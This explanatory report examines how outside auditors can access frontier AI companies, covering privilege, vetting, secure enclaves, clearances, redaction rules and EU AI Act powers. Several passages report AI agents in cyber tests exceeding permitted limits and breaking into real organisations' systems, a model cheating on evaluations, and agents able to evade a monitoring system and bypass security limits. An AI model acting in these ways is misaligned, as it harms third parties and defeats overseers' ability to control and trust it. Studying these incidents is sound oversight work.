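In the United States, attorney–client privilege lets a company withhold from court confidential communications with its lawyers made to seek legal advice. A company that voluntarily shows such a document to an outsider usually loses the privilege, often even if the outsider has signed a confidentiality agreement. The company might then have to give the document to someone who is suing it. This is a concern for OpenAI because, according to ITPro, California sued it in November 2026 and cited the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

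Attorney-client privilege covers communications but not the facts behind them, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A company can withhold its lawyer's memo about an incident and still give the auditor the system logs, approval records and interviews with the engineers. The privilege becomes a problem for the audit if the company has its lawyers run the whole safety investigation and then claims privilege over everything they wrote. To guard against this, the auditor can ask for a list of withheld documents, with the date, author and general subject of each.

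Documents prepared for a lawsuit have separate protection, which is somewhat harder to lose. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical kept this protection when it showed such documents to its financial auditor, because the auditor was not Dow's adversary and had a duty of confidentiality. A court might be less likely to reach the same conclusion about a safety auditor with the right to publish. Congress lets banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. No such rule covers private AI auditors, so AI companies have a better reason to withhold legal advice from them than banks have to withhold it from supervisors.

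### Inside information

Reuters notes that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in potentially major stock-market listings. An auditor inside such a company may learn of a delayed model or a serious incident before investors do. The auditor could trade on that information or pass it to someone who does.

Securities law has ways to deal with auditors learning inside information, because bankers, lawyers and accountants learn the same kind of information before every listing. EU law allows a company to share inside information in the normal course of someone's work, and US rules on selective disclosure by listed companies exempt disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential. The company can put the auditor's staff on its list of insiders, and the auditor can forbid them to hold or trade the company's shares.

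The timing of publication is harder to settle. A damaging report published in the week of a share sale could move the price, so the company's lawyers will want to delay it. But the company may have to tell investors about a finding that serious. If the company and the auditor set a publication date before the work begins, neither can easily time the report to suit the share price.

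## Secure premises, vetting and security clearances

The main security objection to deep access is that attackers could steal a company's secrets from an auditor. A confidentiality agreement can deter the auditor from sharing those secrets, but it can't prevent theft. Every outsider with passwords and a laptop gives attackers another route to the model weights, the source code, or the auditor's notes on how to get dangerous answers out of a model. The tests are also risky, because a capable agent running with its safeguards off can harm people who aren't involved in them.

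### What has gone wrong so far

In 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, classes this as accidental exposure, although whoever posted the files presumably did so deliberately. No auditor of a closed model is publicly known to have received a copy of the weights that could leak in this way.

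Auditors do hold other sensitive material. On 31 August, METR (2026) published an account of two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that let them query publicly available models on METR's account. A researcher with no access to confidential material had put the key on a personal cloud machine. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 of free credit from the developer. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing power and partly because it had no bill to pay.

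In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. They seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had mistakenly left open a route from its public website to a database of unpublished test results. The database should have held only results from public models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

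METR investigated with its own security consultants and made minor wording changes after showing the account to some of the companies it works with. The account is still fairly candid, and any small organisation could make the same mistakes. METR sorts its data into four categories and keeps the two most sensitive behind barriers, but in May some of the data was in the wrong place. The top category includes release dates and records of internal incidents, so it would cover much of what a compliance auditor collects.

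The tests themselves have also caused incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had gone beyond the limits of cybersecurity tests run by two outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute had switched off the filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access, so that they could work as a real attacker would, but had not told them which uses of the internet were allowed. The institute found 19 events in which agents acted outside the simulated network, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitoring detected the activity three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained it within about an hour. At Irregular, a private testing company, a configuration error gave the agents internet access they should not have had, and a model broke into a real website that it mistook for the fictional target.

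Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three similar cases, in which Claude models working in or with an outside test environment gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during the UK institute's testing. Anthropic blames weak operational security, but also the model's reasoning and willingness to do harm.

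Developers have these problems even without outsiders present. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own test. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. People familiar with the company told the newspaper that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. Keeping auditors away from material shared this widely does little to protect it. The incidents support controlling how auditors work far more strongly than they support excluding them.

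### Matching controls to risks

Hurel and colleagues offer the most detailed public guide to these controls, based on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. Google, which has a stake in the subject, supported the project. Their report identifies seven risks.

| Risk | What could happen | Suggested controls include |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone takes the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | Secure enclaves; systems that block exports; session logs; staff screening |
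| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Need-to-know access; review of query patterns; non-compete clauses |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor | None listed under this heading |
| Jailbreaks | Someone learns how to get past the safeguards | Isolated fine-tuning; time-limited testing; agreed rules on disclosure |
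| Accidental exposure | Someone publishes or misplaces sensitive material by mistake | Secure handling environments; training; a duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an auditor's login | Hardware security keys; minimal permissions; monitoring for unusual use |
| Access persistence | An auditor's access stays open after the work ends, and someone exploits it | Credentials that expire automatically; a checklist for closing accounts |

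Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous, because a planted change stays in the model and affects everyone who uses it afterwards. Oddly, their list of controls has no entry for manipulation. A company could remove most of this danger by giving the auditor a separate copy to fine-tune on the company's servers and deleting the copy afterwards.

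Queries and test results have the lowest ratings overall, but queries rate high for jailbreaks, and test results rate high for accidental exposure because the results can reveal where a model's defences are weak. The ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

The ratings cover the model, its data and the machines it runs on, but not approval logs, board minutes or interviews. These are of little use to a thief, and a locked room and a laptop without an internet connection should protect most of them well enough.

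### An auditor's visit, from vetting to departure

Suppose that an auditor has to read test code, search transcripts and interview engineers at a company for three weeks.

Before the visit, the auditor gives the company the names of the people it wants to send. The company checks their identity, work history and conflicts of interest, and may ask for a criminal-record check. This protects against people who would steal information on purpose or whom a rival or foreign government could easily pressure. METR already does background and reference checks when it hires, and trains new staff individually, with mock questions from someone trying to get secrets out of them. Vetting takes the auditor time and can reduce its independence, because a company could reject a well-known critic as a "security risk". The contract should therefore list the grounds for refusal and let the auditor choose the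 replacement.

Hurel and colleagues also propose that companies assess an auditor's security before granting access. Certificates are limited evidence of that security. METR had a SOC 2 Type I certification by February 2026, a month before the first of its two incidents. A Type I report covers whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed on a particular date. The more demanding Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months.

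The auditor works in a set room at the company, on a company laptop that stays there overnight. The laptop connects only to approved systems and blocks copying to outside storage. This protects against theft, malware and the kind of mistake that made METR lose its key in March. But the auditor can't use its own analysis tools or easily ask a colleague elsewhere to look at a puzzling log. The company may also be able to see whatever the auditor types on the laptop, including draft findings. An auditor could write its drafts on a separate machine and let a company security officer check them for agreed kinds of secrets before they leave the building.

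An escort keeps the auditor from seeing whiteboards or overhearing conversations about unrelated projects. How much the escort interferes with the audit depends largely on where they wait during interviews. An escort who walks the auditor to a meeting room and waits outside protects the rest of the building as well as one who sits in, but doesn't hear what an engineer says about a manager.

**Logs and time limits.** The company gives the auditor access only to the systems the audit requires, logs each session, and sets the login to expire on the last day of the audit. If someone steals the login, the company can use the logs to work out what the thief saw, and the login won't work after the audit ends. But the logs also show the company which files the auditor has opened, and a dishonest manager could use that information to prepare explanations or alter related records. A company could reduce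 this risk by keeping the logs with its security team and barring the managers under audit from reading them.

An auditor may find something worrying just before its access expires, so the contract should allow for a return visit. Query limits can also cause problems. If an auditor needs 3,000 runs to measure a rare failure, an automatic monitor may flag them as an attempt to copy the model. The auditor and developer should agree on the number of runs beforehand, and the developer should exempt the auditor from blocks up to that number.

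**Work for rivals.** Reuters reported a proposed ban on working inside two companies at once. Its effect depends on whether it applies to individuals or to whole organisations. If it applied to organisations, METR could not have assessed four companies during the same month for its Frontier Risk Report. A ban on individuals would restrict auditors much less, especially if the auditor also keeps its teams apart. METR lets only the researchers evaluating a non-public model see its output, and even they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda".

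Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control on their list, and the developer and auditor jointly responsible for the contractual ones. Giving the developer the technical controls is sensible because it owns the systems, but it also lets the company under audit cut off the auditor's access at any time and describe this as a security measure. An auditor should record every such interruption and report any that affected its conclusions.

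### Three weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI used several of these arrangements together from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to stress-test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour, according to METR's *Updates*. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, were escorted on site, and worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises.

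The researchers reported weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a summary, and they had not verified the fixes when they published it.

The exercise suggests that a company can give outsiders deep access and still protect its secrets. OpenAI let them read the code of a security system while tightly controlling the room, the people and the machines. There is no public sign that anything leaked, though the exercise involved only two people over three weeks. It also covered only one system. An audit of whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework would probably involve more departments and more confidential records.

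Some of these terms would be hard to maintain in a larger audit. Two researchers working for three weeks is six person-weeks. According to thezvi, Apollo Research plans to have six people work within OpenAI for four months, which is about 100 person-weeks. Escorting a team that size everywhere would occupy several employees almost full-time, so the company would have more reason to rely on vetting and logs.

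### Running tests on weights the auditor doesn't hold

Auditors rarely need their own copy of the weights, even for white-box tests. The company can run the auditor's code on its own servers, block exports, and return only the results. This protects the weights well, partly because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the system lets out at most 10 megabytes a day, a thief would need

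10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per day = 100,000 days

or about 270 years to get all of it out. The same limit would let through thousands of pages of text a day, so it does nothing to protect a training method that fits on one page. For that, the company has to restrict what the auditor's code can read, or have someone inspect the output.

When the company runs the code, it can usually see the auditor's test questions as well. It could then train the next model to answer them. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the owner can't normally read, can protect both sides:

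1. The auditor and the company agree on a program and on what it may output, such as one score per question.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip produces a signed fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. Both sides compare the fingerprint with that of the program they agreed on.
4. If the fingerprints match, the company supplies a key that unlocks the weights inside the enclave, and the auditor supplies one that unlocks the questions.
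5. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed output.

In principle, the auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond the scores, and the company never sees the questions. The double-blind test of a small Gemini model in August 2026 was designed to achieve the same result.

An enclave suits a fixed test better than an investigation. An auditor who sees a strange score can't search the model's activations for a reason unless the agreed program allows it, and each change to the program may need the company's approval. The auditor also has to check that the company supplied the right model. The auditor can compare a fingerprint of the weights in the enclave with one from the servers that customers use, but needs a reason to trust the second fingerprint.

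Enclaves also have technical weaknesses. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secrets from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors by attaching cheap equipment to the computer's memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine. If the machine is in the company's data centre, the weights are at no greater risk than before, but a determined company might be able to read the auditor's questions.

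### When an auditor needs a clearance

A security clearance is a government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information, whose disclosure could damage national security. Being valuable or dangerous does not by itself make model weights or training code classified. An auditor checking whether an officer approved a release on time needs the company's permission but does not need a clearance.

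Auditors need security clearances and secure premises mainly for tests concerning weapons and cyber threats. If a model describes how to build part of a nuclear weapon, an expert may have to compare the description with classified designs to judge whether it would work. US law restricts information on nuclear-weapon design no matter who produces it, so the model's answer might itself be secret. Testers may also need classified intelligence to know which methods a hostile state's hackers already use, and therefore whether a model would add anything.

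In both the United States and the United Kingdom, a government body or a contractor doing government work has to sponsor anyone seeking a security clearance, so neither an auditor nor an AI company can simply apply for one. The checks can take months. The United States clears only its own citizens, with narrow exceptions. The United Kingdom is less strict about nationality, but normally expects several years of residence and reserves some posts for its nationals. Private auditors can hold clearances if they work on a suitable government contract, but they may see only the classified information they need for that work. Requiring clearances for audits in general would exclude many foreign AI safety researchers and would let a government remove an unwelcome auditor by withdrawing its sponsorship.

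Government institutes have a clear advantage here. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. Both can sponsor their staff for clearances and get help from intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of the company's models in cyber, chemical, biological and other areas relevant to national security. Hurel and colleagues report that the US government refocused CAISI on national security in 2025 and that the UK institute tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

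Clearance doesn't give the institutes any right to a company's records, and OpenAI's agreements with both institutes are voluntary. Clearance also doesn't make a test safe, since the UK institute's agents exceeded their permitted limits, as a private tester's agents did. The institutes have mostly tested models and safeguards, not companies' conduct.

Governments can sometimes turn classified knowledge into something that people without clearance can use. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's Claude models and then gave the company a list of warning signs for conversations about building such weapons. It wrote the list in a form that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and Anthropic used it to build a filter.

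A compliance audit could divide the work similarly. If a company promises to have government experts test each new model for knowledge of nuclear weapons, an auditor without clearance can check when the test took place, which checkpoint the experts received and whether the results reached the right officer before release. A cleared institute can confirm that the test was sound and that the model stayed below the threshold. The auditor would have to rely on the institute's confirmation and report that as a scope limitation.

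## Confidentiality agreements, redaction and the right to publish

An auditor that has been vetted and given access to internal records may still have no right to publish its findings. A developer controls what an auditor can see mainly through system permissions, and what the auditor can disclose through a confidentiality agreement. Even an auditor with nearly complete access may be allowed to publish only a page of general statements, while a researcher who queries the public model can usually publish all the results.

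Whether anyone outside the company learns what an auditor found depends on what the auditor signed before it started. In an invented example, a company commits that a named officer will approve each model after seeing the test results. The auditor finds that the officer approved a model on 12 March, when two of the nine danger tests were still running, and that the last test finished on 16 March.

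### The agreement, clause by clause

Most agreements begin by defining confidential information. A narrow definition covers trade secrets, users' data and a few other listed categories, while a broad one covers everything the auditor learns that isn't already public. The early approval is hardly a trade secret, since a competitor couldn't use it. But it isn't public, so a broad definition lets the company treat the finding as confidential. Sometimes even the existence of the work is secret. METR (2026) puts the developer's name in its most restricted category when the work concerns a non-public model.

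An advance-review clause lets the company read the draft before publication. This can help the auditor, because the company might point out, for example, that an unfinished test repeated an earlier one. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to ask for their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. The clause needs a deadline after which the auditor may publish anyway, or the company can hold up a report by never finishing its review.

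A consent clause lets the company block publication of an auditor's whole report or only of the confidential information in it. Reuters saw a contract of the second kind, which lets a developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information. If the agreement defines confidential information broadly, the two kinds differ little in practice, because nearly every useful sentence in a compliance audit relies on non-public information.

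A redaction clause lets the company have particular passages removed. The agreement should state the permitted grounds and who decides whether a passage meets them. The biosecurity group SecureBio does not let developers remove results to conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also chooses to withhold some material itself, such as biological details that could help someone do harm. Because either side may be behind a cut, it helps readers to know who asked for each one.

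Letting the auditor disclose that it made redactions does the company very little harm. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from the public report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of it had affected the conclusions. A list like this reveals no secrets, and readers can see from it that the cuts concerned supporting detail.

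Someone other than the managers under audit should receive the unredacted report, because otherwise those managers may be the only people who read the full findings. The board is an obvious choice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* names the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the recipient, and disputes over redactions can go to the same committee. That is quicker than going to court, but it keeps the decision inside the organisation. A neutral reader could judge disputed passages instead. METR (2025) did something similar for a report Anthropic wrote itself, and judged the redactions accurately marked and, on balance, justified.

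The auditor's duty of confidence usually continues after the audit ends, often for several years, and for trade secrets it lasts as long as they stay secret. A long duty is sensible for a training method but harder to defend for the approval date of a model the company has since retired. The agreement should also settle whether the auditor may correct its report later and whether it may reply if the company publicly misdescribes the findings.

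The US Defend Trade Secrets Act exempts a person from trade-secret liability for telling a government official or a lawyer about a secret, in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. Breaking a voluntary safety framework may not violate any law, so this narrow exception might not help an auditor who wanted to report the early approval.

### Three rules for the same finding

The table shows what the public might read about the early approval under three different rules.

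| Rule | What the published report might contain | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| The company approves the whole text | "The company has a written approval procedure, and a named officer approved the model." | The procedure exists. The auditor may have found nothing wrong, or the company may have struck the finding out. |
| The company redacts secrets, and the auditor may say so | "The officer approved the model before two of nine tests were complete. We removed the names of the tests at the company's request, which does not affect this conclusion." | The company broke its commitment, and the missing detail doesn't change that. |
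| The company redacts, and the auditor may not say so | "The officer approved the model on 12 March." | The approval has a date. Nothing suggests that a sentence about the tests is missing. |

A rough calculation shows how much the rule matters. Say that a reader begins with a 20% suspicion that the company approved the model early. The auditor always notices an early approval, and the company gets the finding removed 70% of the time if it can do so without leaving a trace. When the published report mentions no early approval, the chance that there was one is still

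(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

An audit does little to reduce a reader's suspicion if the company can treat a finding as confidential, whether it approves the whole text or makes redactions that the auditor can't mention.

If the auditor must flag every redaction that matters to its conclusions, a report with no finding and no flag brings the chance close to zero. Suppose the company still removes the finding 70% of the time, and also removes something important about approvals, for good reasons, in 10% of the cases where nothing went wrong. A flag then raises the reader's suspicion to

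(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 64%

The flag doesn't prove a breach, but it gives a regulator or journalist a specific place to start asking questions. The numbers are invented, and a real auditor would miss some breaches. Even so, a company that keeps its promises has a reason to prefer this rule, because under the other two a clean report is only weak evidence that it kept them.

A company with the right to approve the whole text can ask for a kinder tone or stop the report, whereas one that can only redact has to claim secrecy for each cut and leave the rest as the auditor wrote it. Under the redaction rule, if the agreement defines confidential information narrowly and a neutral reader settles disputes, the finding about the approval would probably stay in the report, even if the auditor could not mention the cuts.

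Redactions remove information the auditor saw, but readers also need to know what it never saw. The auditor states this in a scope limitation. If the company didn't provide the log for the ninth of nine tests, for example, the auditor should state that it could not establish when that test finished and that its conclusion covers only the other eight. Otherwise, readers would assume that it had checked all nine, and the missing log might be the one for biological weapons. But the company's refusal to provide a log is also non-public, so under a broad definition of confidential information the company could redact the scope limitation too. The agreement should therefore bar the company from redacting statements about the audit's scope or about redactions.

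A report can also leave out evidence without redacting it. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions. But the section relied heavily on Anthropic's summaries of non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models. METR said it had not reviewed whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate.

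### What METR could publish in 2026

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's (2026) summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it in June. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it reported that their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

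In its published summary, METR said it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI approved the text anyway, which suggests that it was restrained in using its power to block publication. But an informal understanding lasts only as long as the company chooses to honour it, and if OpenAI had blocked a conclusion, the public would not have seen it.

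The Frontier Risk Report came closest to the rule that the auditor may disclose redactions. METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies, which then approved the non-public information that METR could use. In the public report, METR stated that no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. METR judged importance itself and mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not note the removal of some "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims. This seems tolerable if METR's judgement is sound, but readers have to trust that judgement. A count of all the redactions, with a category for each, would let them rely on it less.

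METR and Redwood Research accepted the most restrictive rule for their three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and The Straits Times reports that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two groups could not independently disclose those redactions. The summary still included the findings that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and that OpenAI's Codex agents might bypass security limits and act with all of a user's permissions.

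Keeping much of the report private was reasonable, because a detailed account of how to evade a monitor could help people or AI agents do so. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators said they had not intended the pilot to give the public full transparency about the system. But the risk of helping attackers doesn't justify hiding that something was redacted, because a note such as "We removed two attack methods" wouldn't help them. As it is, readers know that the monitoring system had serious flaws, but not whether the summary includes the worst of them.

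### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. Two people with knowledge of the talks said the companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

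Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

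The companies' replies and the anonymous accounts could both be accurate. Anthropic disputed the description of "all" its discussions, so the description may still fit some of them. A company can also give up approval of the full text but keep most of its control if it may redact everything non-public. OpenAI's description of its standard practice doesn't match the terms for the monitoring report, though METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

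Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators seems hard to justify. A newcomer is more likely to misread a log or publish a secret by accident, which is a reason for a longer advance review but not for requiring the company to approve the newcomer's conclusions. The rule also gives new evaluators a motive to please Anthropic, since Anthropic decides when the working relationship is good enough for them to publish freely.

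### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators had tried to agree on their own terms before these negotiations. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that the research non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist. SecureBio, which helped develop it, sets out its own practices under five of the standard's headings.

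| AEF-1 heading | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Obtaining sufficient access and resources | Tests a version close to the released product, asks for another without safety filters or safety training, and reports if its access was inadequate |
| Minimizing conflicts of interest | Discloses its funding and refuses money that depends on the results |
| Ensuring analytic autonomy | Chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the written report |
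| Describing transparent methods and results | Lists the tests, settings, results, model versions and period of access |
| Protecting sensitive information | Withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property, and states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions |

SecureBio lets developers read a report before publication and identify confidential business information, but doesn't let them rewrite its conclusions. In the hypothetical case, it would publish the early approval and remove only details that were actually confidential. Another member could meet the same standard differently.

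An evaluators' standard can't bind a developer that hasn't agreed to it. SecureBio can turn down a bad contract, but the company can then hire a less demanding evaluator. The standard has more force if many evaluators insist on it, and readers can use it to compare the terms of different audits. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum went further in an open letter about the companies' plans. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. It also asks companies to let evaluators report where their conclusions differ from those of company employees, which would help in the many cases where the two sides interpret the same log differently. More than 200 people had signed the letter by October.

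Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps in its conflict-of-interest rules. By his account, its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid competitors from controlling them. The forum could close such gaps by amending the text. He also objects that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. This problem is harder to fix because the company decides whom to invite.

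### Writing with the next invitation in mind

An auditor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, although it uses a large amount of free model access, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It could probably survive financially without any one developer. But it needs a developer's permission to examine unreleased models or internal records, and the developer can refuse without giving a reason. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls this a "lopsided power dynamic". Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

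METR's disclosures are the best evidence that this dependence affects what auditors write. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR said its need for good working relationships had influenced its decision to let companies withdraw silently and had given it "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood acknowledged that fear of deterring developers had affected their drafting and that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

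Some of those edits may have improved the report, since a company can point out a confusing paragraph as well as anyone. But emphasis matters, and the report would be accurate whether the auditor put the early approval in the opening summary or in a footnote on page 40.

Some evidence also counts against the strongest version of the argument, that auditors who want to return will hide bad news. METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in June, and OpenAI let METR test the monitoring system in July. In August, METR published the Hugging Face report, which criticized the data OpenAI had first supplied, and OpenAI still chose METR as one of four embedded evaluators in November, as thezvi notes. METR also volunteered the information about its own compromises, which an auditor trying to please the companies would have withheld.

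This record is biased because the public can see the criticism METR published but not the criticism it dropped. METR is also unusually well known, so a company that excluded it would attract attention, and a small evaluator might have less freedom. The evidence is consistent with METR censoring itself on wording, emphasis and which redactions to fight, but it doesn't show that METR suppressed a conclusion. Someone with access to both the private and public versions of several reports could test this more directly by checking whether the public versions are consistently milder in ways that confidentiality can't explain.

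An auditor would have less fear of losing its own access if its contract covered several audits and the company could not end it over an unfavourable finding. Financial regulation offers another remedy. When a US listed company changes its financial auditor, it must disclose whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe certain disagreements from the previous two years. The former auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with this account. A similar rule would stop an AI developer from quietly dropping an auditor and rule out the silent exits that METR allowed.

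Neither measure would remove the concern that METR and Redwood described after the Hugging Face investigation, because that concern applies to developers in general. Even an auditor that never expected to work with OpenAI again might soften a report so that the next company with a serious incident would let outsiders in. That pressure will remain as long as companies can refuse outside auditors.

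## Access as a legal right or as a company's permission

METR can work inside a developer only if the developer invites it. An auditor that the law requires a developer to hire doesn't depend on an invitation, and neither does an official who can order the developer to hand over evidence.

| Basis of access | Example | Who decides what the outsider sees | What a refusal can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
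| The company's permission | The four outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026 | The company, within any contract it has signed | A gap in the report, bad publicity or a contract dispute |
| A condition of a required audit | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | The law in broad terms, then the auditor and the company | An incomplete audit, and possibly a breach of the law |
| An authority's power to compel | Requests from the European Commission; subpoenas from a state attorney general | The authority, subject to the courts | Fines or a court order |

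A contract can make permission last longer, because a company that promises four months of access and ends it after one has broken an agreement. But the auditor might recover only its fee, and the public has no claim. OpenAI announced its four assessors on the day California sued it over its agents' cyberattacks. Mills (2026) points out in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* that the state wants a court to order changes, which OpenAI couldn't later withdraw as it could a voluntary programme.

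### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed access rules. It covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based, and the European Commission enforces it through its AI Office.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documents that the Act requires, and any further information it needs to assess whether the company has complied. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information. The Commission can fine a company that doesn't answer, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.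 It gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026 and made its first binding requests that month.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself when the answers under Article 91 are insufficient or when it needs to investigate large-scale dangers, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Refusing access carries the same maximum fine.

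The Act doesn't define those technical means, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) does. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, access may include:

- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model;
- any level of access that the company gives its own employees.

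The Commission can set minimum speeds and volumes for the evaluation, so a company can't comply by providing an API that answers one question a minute. It can also make the company stop logging the Commission's activity where the evaluation's integrity or confidentiality requires it. In a voluntary audit, the company's logs may show managers which files worry the auditor.

These powers apply to "access to a general-purpose AI model", which does not include approval emails, so the Commission would have to use Article 91 to see who approved a release. Neither article lets it search a company's offices or question staff there, as EU competition investigators can. It could therefore obtain an officer's signed approval and the results the officer received, but would probably need the company's cooperation to ask the officer about them in person.

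The Commission enforces the EU AI Act's requirement that developers of the most capable models evaluate and reduce serious risks, but the Act doesn't make every promise in a company's safety framework legally binding. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice narrows this gap. Companies that sign it commit to assess at least once a year whether they have followed their framework, including any failures and the reasons for them, and to send that assessment to the AI Office. The Commission could then use Article 91 of the Act to request the records behind the assessment.

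### Experts, secrets and the Code of Practice

When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider the expert's ownership, management, staff and funding ties, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. But METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators gained much of their experience through agreements with developers, so those who know the systems best may also have the most ties to account for. The developer can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but the Commission decides.

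Article 78 addresses the trade-secret objection by requiring officials to protect confidential business information, including source code, request only what is strictly necessary, and delete data they no longer need. Under the implementing regulation, outside experts must also follow the rules on data, maintain suitable security, and observe the EU's general duty of professional secrecy, which continues after their work ends.

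If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can make a company justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted copy and briefly describe what each redaction covers. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the document as non-confidential. This is stricter than the contracts OpenAI and Anthropic have offered evaluators, under which a company may be able to remove anything that isn't public. The public may still learn less than it would from a voluntary audit, because the regulation doesn't oblige the Commission or its experts to publish an evaluation.

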